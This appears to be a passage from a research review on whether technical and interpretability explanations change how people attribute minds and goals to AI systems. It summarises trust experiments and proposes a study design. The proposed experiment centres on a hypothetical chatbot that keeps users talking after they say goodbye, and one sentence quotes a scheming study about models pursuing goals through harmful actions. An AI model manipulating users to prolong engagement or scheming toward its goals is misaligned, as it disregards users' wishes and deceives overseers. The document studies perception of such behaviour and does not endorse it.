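Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
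| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional, including intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

The overall difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the published intervals. The companion video mentioned five of the capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded those five, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

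The machine video did not clearly lower attributions. Based on the published averages, the machine and tool groups had a combined mean of about 2.38, compared with 2.44 for people who saw no video. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true fall of up to about 0.24 points.

Two features of the study made a fall in ratings harder to detect. The capacities closest to having goals, such as intentions, were in the emotional group, where ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. The machine video also used some human terms, calling one stage of prediction "context understanding" and comparing the model's attention mechanism to the way viewers pay attention to clues. A more strictly mechanical description might have had a larger effect. But cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall, and the researchers found no sign that the machine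 video changed beliefs about mental capacities.

A second study in August 2025 had 604 new participants and covered ten of the capacities. The effects of the videos did not differ detectably from those in the first study, nine months earlier. Average ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of emotional ones had barely changed.

Participants in the second study also answered factual questions after reading answers from an invented language model called Theta. Overall, the videos did not change how often people accepted Theta's answers. But when an answer contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video accepted it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. A mechanical description may therefore make people more careful without changing their view of the system's mind.

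None of the participants saw an internal finding. They watched several minutes of video about language models in general, so the results may not apply to a single sentence about one system's behaviour. The companion video also differed from the others in its images as well as its message, showing the model as a robot rather than a labelled box. Most importantly, no video combined the companion message with technical detail about how the models work, so the study can't show whether such detail would have made that message more convincing.

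### Do empty explanations earn trust?

Earlier experiments on uninformative explanations of AI systems mostly measured trust, which is only indirect evidence about whether people see goals in a system. People don't always trust a system more when they attribute more of a mind to it. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, people who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models than people who saw the tool video, but trusted the models' outputs less.

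Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) took the idea for *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* from a 1978 experiment at a library copying machine. A "placebic" explanation has the form of a reason but gives no information. When someone asked to go first with a few pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. With the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost the same as the 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush.

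In the 2019 study, 30 people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. One group of ten saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third learned that the algorithm used the details to work out calorie and nutrient needs. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said that the mother disliked it.

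| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Placebic explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, but the groups were tiny and everyone in them had a background in information technology. The difference between none and four people choosing the salad could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.09). One of the placebic explanations also had some content. It said that the recommended meal would give users the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, so anyone who believed this had a reason to choose the salad.

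Spillner, Ringe and colleagues got a less worrying result in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023). They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI that was right only half the time. Half the participants also read "bogus" explanations, which ChatGPT had written to sound plausible but which were unrelated to how the predictions were made.

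Seven of the 40 people who read the bogus explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI's, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions. Yet people who read the explanations reported slightly more trust (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them hard to sway with or without an explanation.

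A larger experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), distinguished satisfaction from learning. It had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim an American state pension. An AI agent gave one group useful explanations, such as that people with long lives should claim later to get higher monthly payments. It gave another group placebic explanations, such as that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanations.

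In a later test without help, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years after placebic explanations and 2.9 years after none. People were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or placebic. As with superfluous neuroscience, readers could be pleased with an explanation that taught them nothing. But placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied with their practice than no explanation did.

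### The "trust junk" experiment

*Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, by Wall, Matzen and colleagues, introduced the term "trust junk" in 2024 for visual displays that increase trust in an AI system but have no meaningful connection with its model or data. The paper is a review of 65 papers and includes no new experiment.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) then tested the idea in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a deliberately unfair model to predict who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%).

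The 83 participants judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

People in the third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. They were more satisfied with the explanation than people in either of the other groups, and they trusted the model more than the first group did, by about 0.8 standard deviations (estimated from the published statistics). In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the groups given more information. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

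These effects are much larger than the usual effect of superfluous neuroscience, though groups of fewer than 30 people give imprecise estimates. The added details also gave people a false picture of the model, whereas superfluous neuroscience is merely irrelevant. Charts of grades and test scores made it look as if the model used them, and the similar candidates were shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide the discrimination.

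The experiment suggests that technical detail might lead people to attribute more goals to a system by making it seem more sophisticated. The charts made a crude rule look like a considered judgment. The researchers did not test whether this affects goal attribution, since they asked about trust, satisfaction and fairness.

### Studies that showed people a model's internals

Showing people how a model works doesn't always make them rely on it more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw which features the model used and how it weighted each one, while others saw only its predictions.

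Seeing the model's internals did not make people follow its predictions significantly more closely. In the first two experiments, people who saw them were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its prediction for a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms. In the last experiment, this disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual apartments. The numbers had probably distracted people rather than made the model seem more credible.

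The study closest to current interpretability research is *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before chatting with it, some saw a diagram of the personality traits that the model's activations predicted, such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

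The researchers found the pattern for each trait by subtraction, as Lindsey did for capital letters, using instructions to show the trait and instructions to show its opposite. They then calculated how far the activations *a* from a participant's instructions pointed in the direction of that pattern, *b*:

score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖*b*‖ is the length of the pattern. After some rescaling, the diagram showed a high score as a long segment.

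People who saw the diagram trusted their chatbot more. Karny and colleagues did not ask them whether the chatbot had goals, so we can't tell from this study whether technical details make people see more goals or fewer. No group saw a meaningless diagram either, so people may have responded to the information or just to the display's scientific appearance.

The labels "empathetic" and "hallucinatory" also looked equally authoritative in the diagram, although the scores behind them differed in quality. In the researchers' checks on artificial instructions, the intended level of a trait accounted for at least 73% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination.

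*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) did ask about goals. Participants saw explanations of how an AI agent played a game and chose which of four goals it had, such as surviving or eating dots. One method highlighted the features that mattered most to the agent's network. People who saw these highlights consistently chose the same wrong goal, apparently because they and the network relied on different features to achieve the same outcome. Accurate information about a network's internals can therefore lead people to infer the wrong goal. But participants already knew that the agent had one of the four goals, so the study can't show whether such information makes people see a goal where they would otherwise see none.

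*PatchLens* (2026), a November paper on interpretability tools for non-experts, confirms that there is little evidence. Almost everything known about how users read interpretability results comes from studies of other methods, mainly those that show which inputs influenced a prediction. Explanations made trust in language models more appropriate in some studies and inflated it in others. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people reported more understanding and trust when technical charts about an AI system came with written explanations from a language model.

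### An experiment that could answer the question

A suitable experiment would keep the system's behaviour the same and change only what people learn about its internals. For example, everyone could read that researchers tested a chatbot in 100 conversations, and that in 40 of them it asked another question after the user said goodbye. Each participant would then see one of four versions:

| Version | Added sentence |
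|---|---|
| No addition | None |
| Irrelevant technical sentence | The chatbot turns each word into a list of numbers and passes these through its layers. |
| Finding with a goal-laden label | When the user said goodbye, a "desire for company" pattern became active in the chatbot's middle layers. |
| Same finding in mechanical terms | When the user said goodbye, a "start of question" pattern became active in the chatbot's middle layers. |

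The last two versions report the same measurement and differ only in the label. The goal-laden label is realistic, since Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of scheming that described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals".

Before the main experiment, interpretability researchers would test whether an added sentence is relevant. They would read the behaviour report and estimate the chance that the chatbot would prolong the conversation in some other way if it couldn't ask questions, then read the added sentence and estimate again. A sentence that doesn't change their estimates would count as irrelevant, so it should not change a layperson's view of the chatbot's goals either. With 40 researchers and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in their changes, the average change would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

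Participants would rate how satisfying they found the report as an explanation of the behaviour and, separately, how strongly the chatbot wanted to keep the user talking. Half of them should answer the goal question first, in case one answer influences the other. A pilot study should confirm that goal ratings for the basic report fall near the middle of the scale, since Chen and colleagues had a problem with ratings close to the bottom.

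Participants should also make the same prediction as the experts. Someone who has just read the word "desire" may repeat it in a rating without believing that the chatbot has a goal. If that person also expects the chatbot to find another way to continue the conversation, the label has changed their expectations as well as their wording.

If technical detail makes a system look like machinery, people should see fewer goals in it when they read the irrelevant technical sentence than when they don't. The extra length could also affect the ratings, so another group should read an equally long non-technical sentence, such as one about when the tests took place.

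The two labels test the effect of wording. But if people see more goals after reading "desire for company" than after "start of question", the word "desire" alone might explain the difference. To test whether the technical detail also matters, two more groups should read similar claims without the internal finding. One group would read that the chatbot wanted company, and the other that question words had become more likely. If technical detail makes claims more convincing, adding the finding should raise goal attribution for the first claim and lower it for the second. If detail makes the chatbot seem more like a machine, adding the finding should lower goal attribution for both claims.

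**How many people?** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Size of effect | Comparable result | People per group | Total for four groups |
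|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Companion video and mental capacities | about 100 | about 400 |
| 0.20 | Close to the pooled effect of neuroscience when each person sees one version | about 390 | about 1,570 |
| 0.09 | Pooled effect of neuroscience on agreement | about 1,940 | about 7,750 |

Detecting an effect of 0.20 would require about 390 people per group, or about 520 with a standard correction for three comparisons. An experiment with 390 people per group would have only about a 24% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, so a null result would not rule out an effect that small. Attributing a goal is more like agreeing with a claim than being satisfied with an explanation, so researchers should plan for the smaller effect if they can afford it.

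Testing whether detail makes claims more convincing requires comparing two differences, which gives a noisier estimate than measuring one. If adding the finding raises goal attribution by 0.20 with one claim and lowers it by 0.20 with the other, the two effects differ by 0.40, and about 200 people per group would be enough. If it changes goal attribution by 0.20 with only one claim, the researchers would need nearly 800 per group.

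The chatbot that won't say goodbye is also only one example, and a single example can give unusual results, as the curse of knowledge item did. The researchers should write perhaps ten reports about different behaviours and give each participant just one, so that nobody can compare the labels. Some reports should also include a finding that experts consider relevant, for example that suppressing the pattern stops the chatbot from prolonging conversations by any method. If readers respond as strongly to a label that implies a goal as they do to that evidence, the wording is misleading them.
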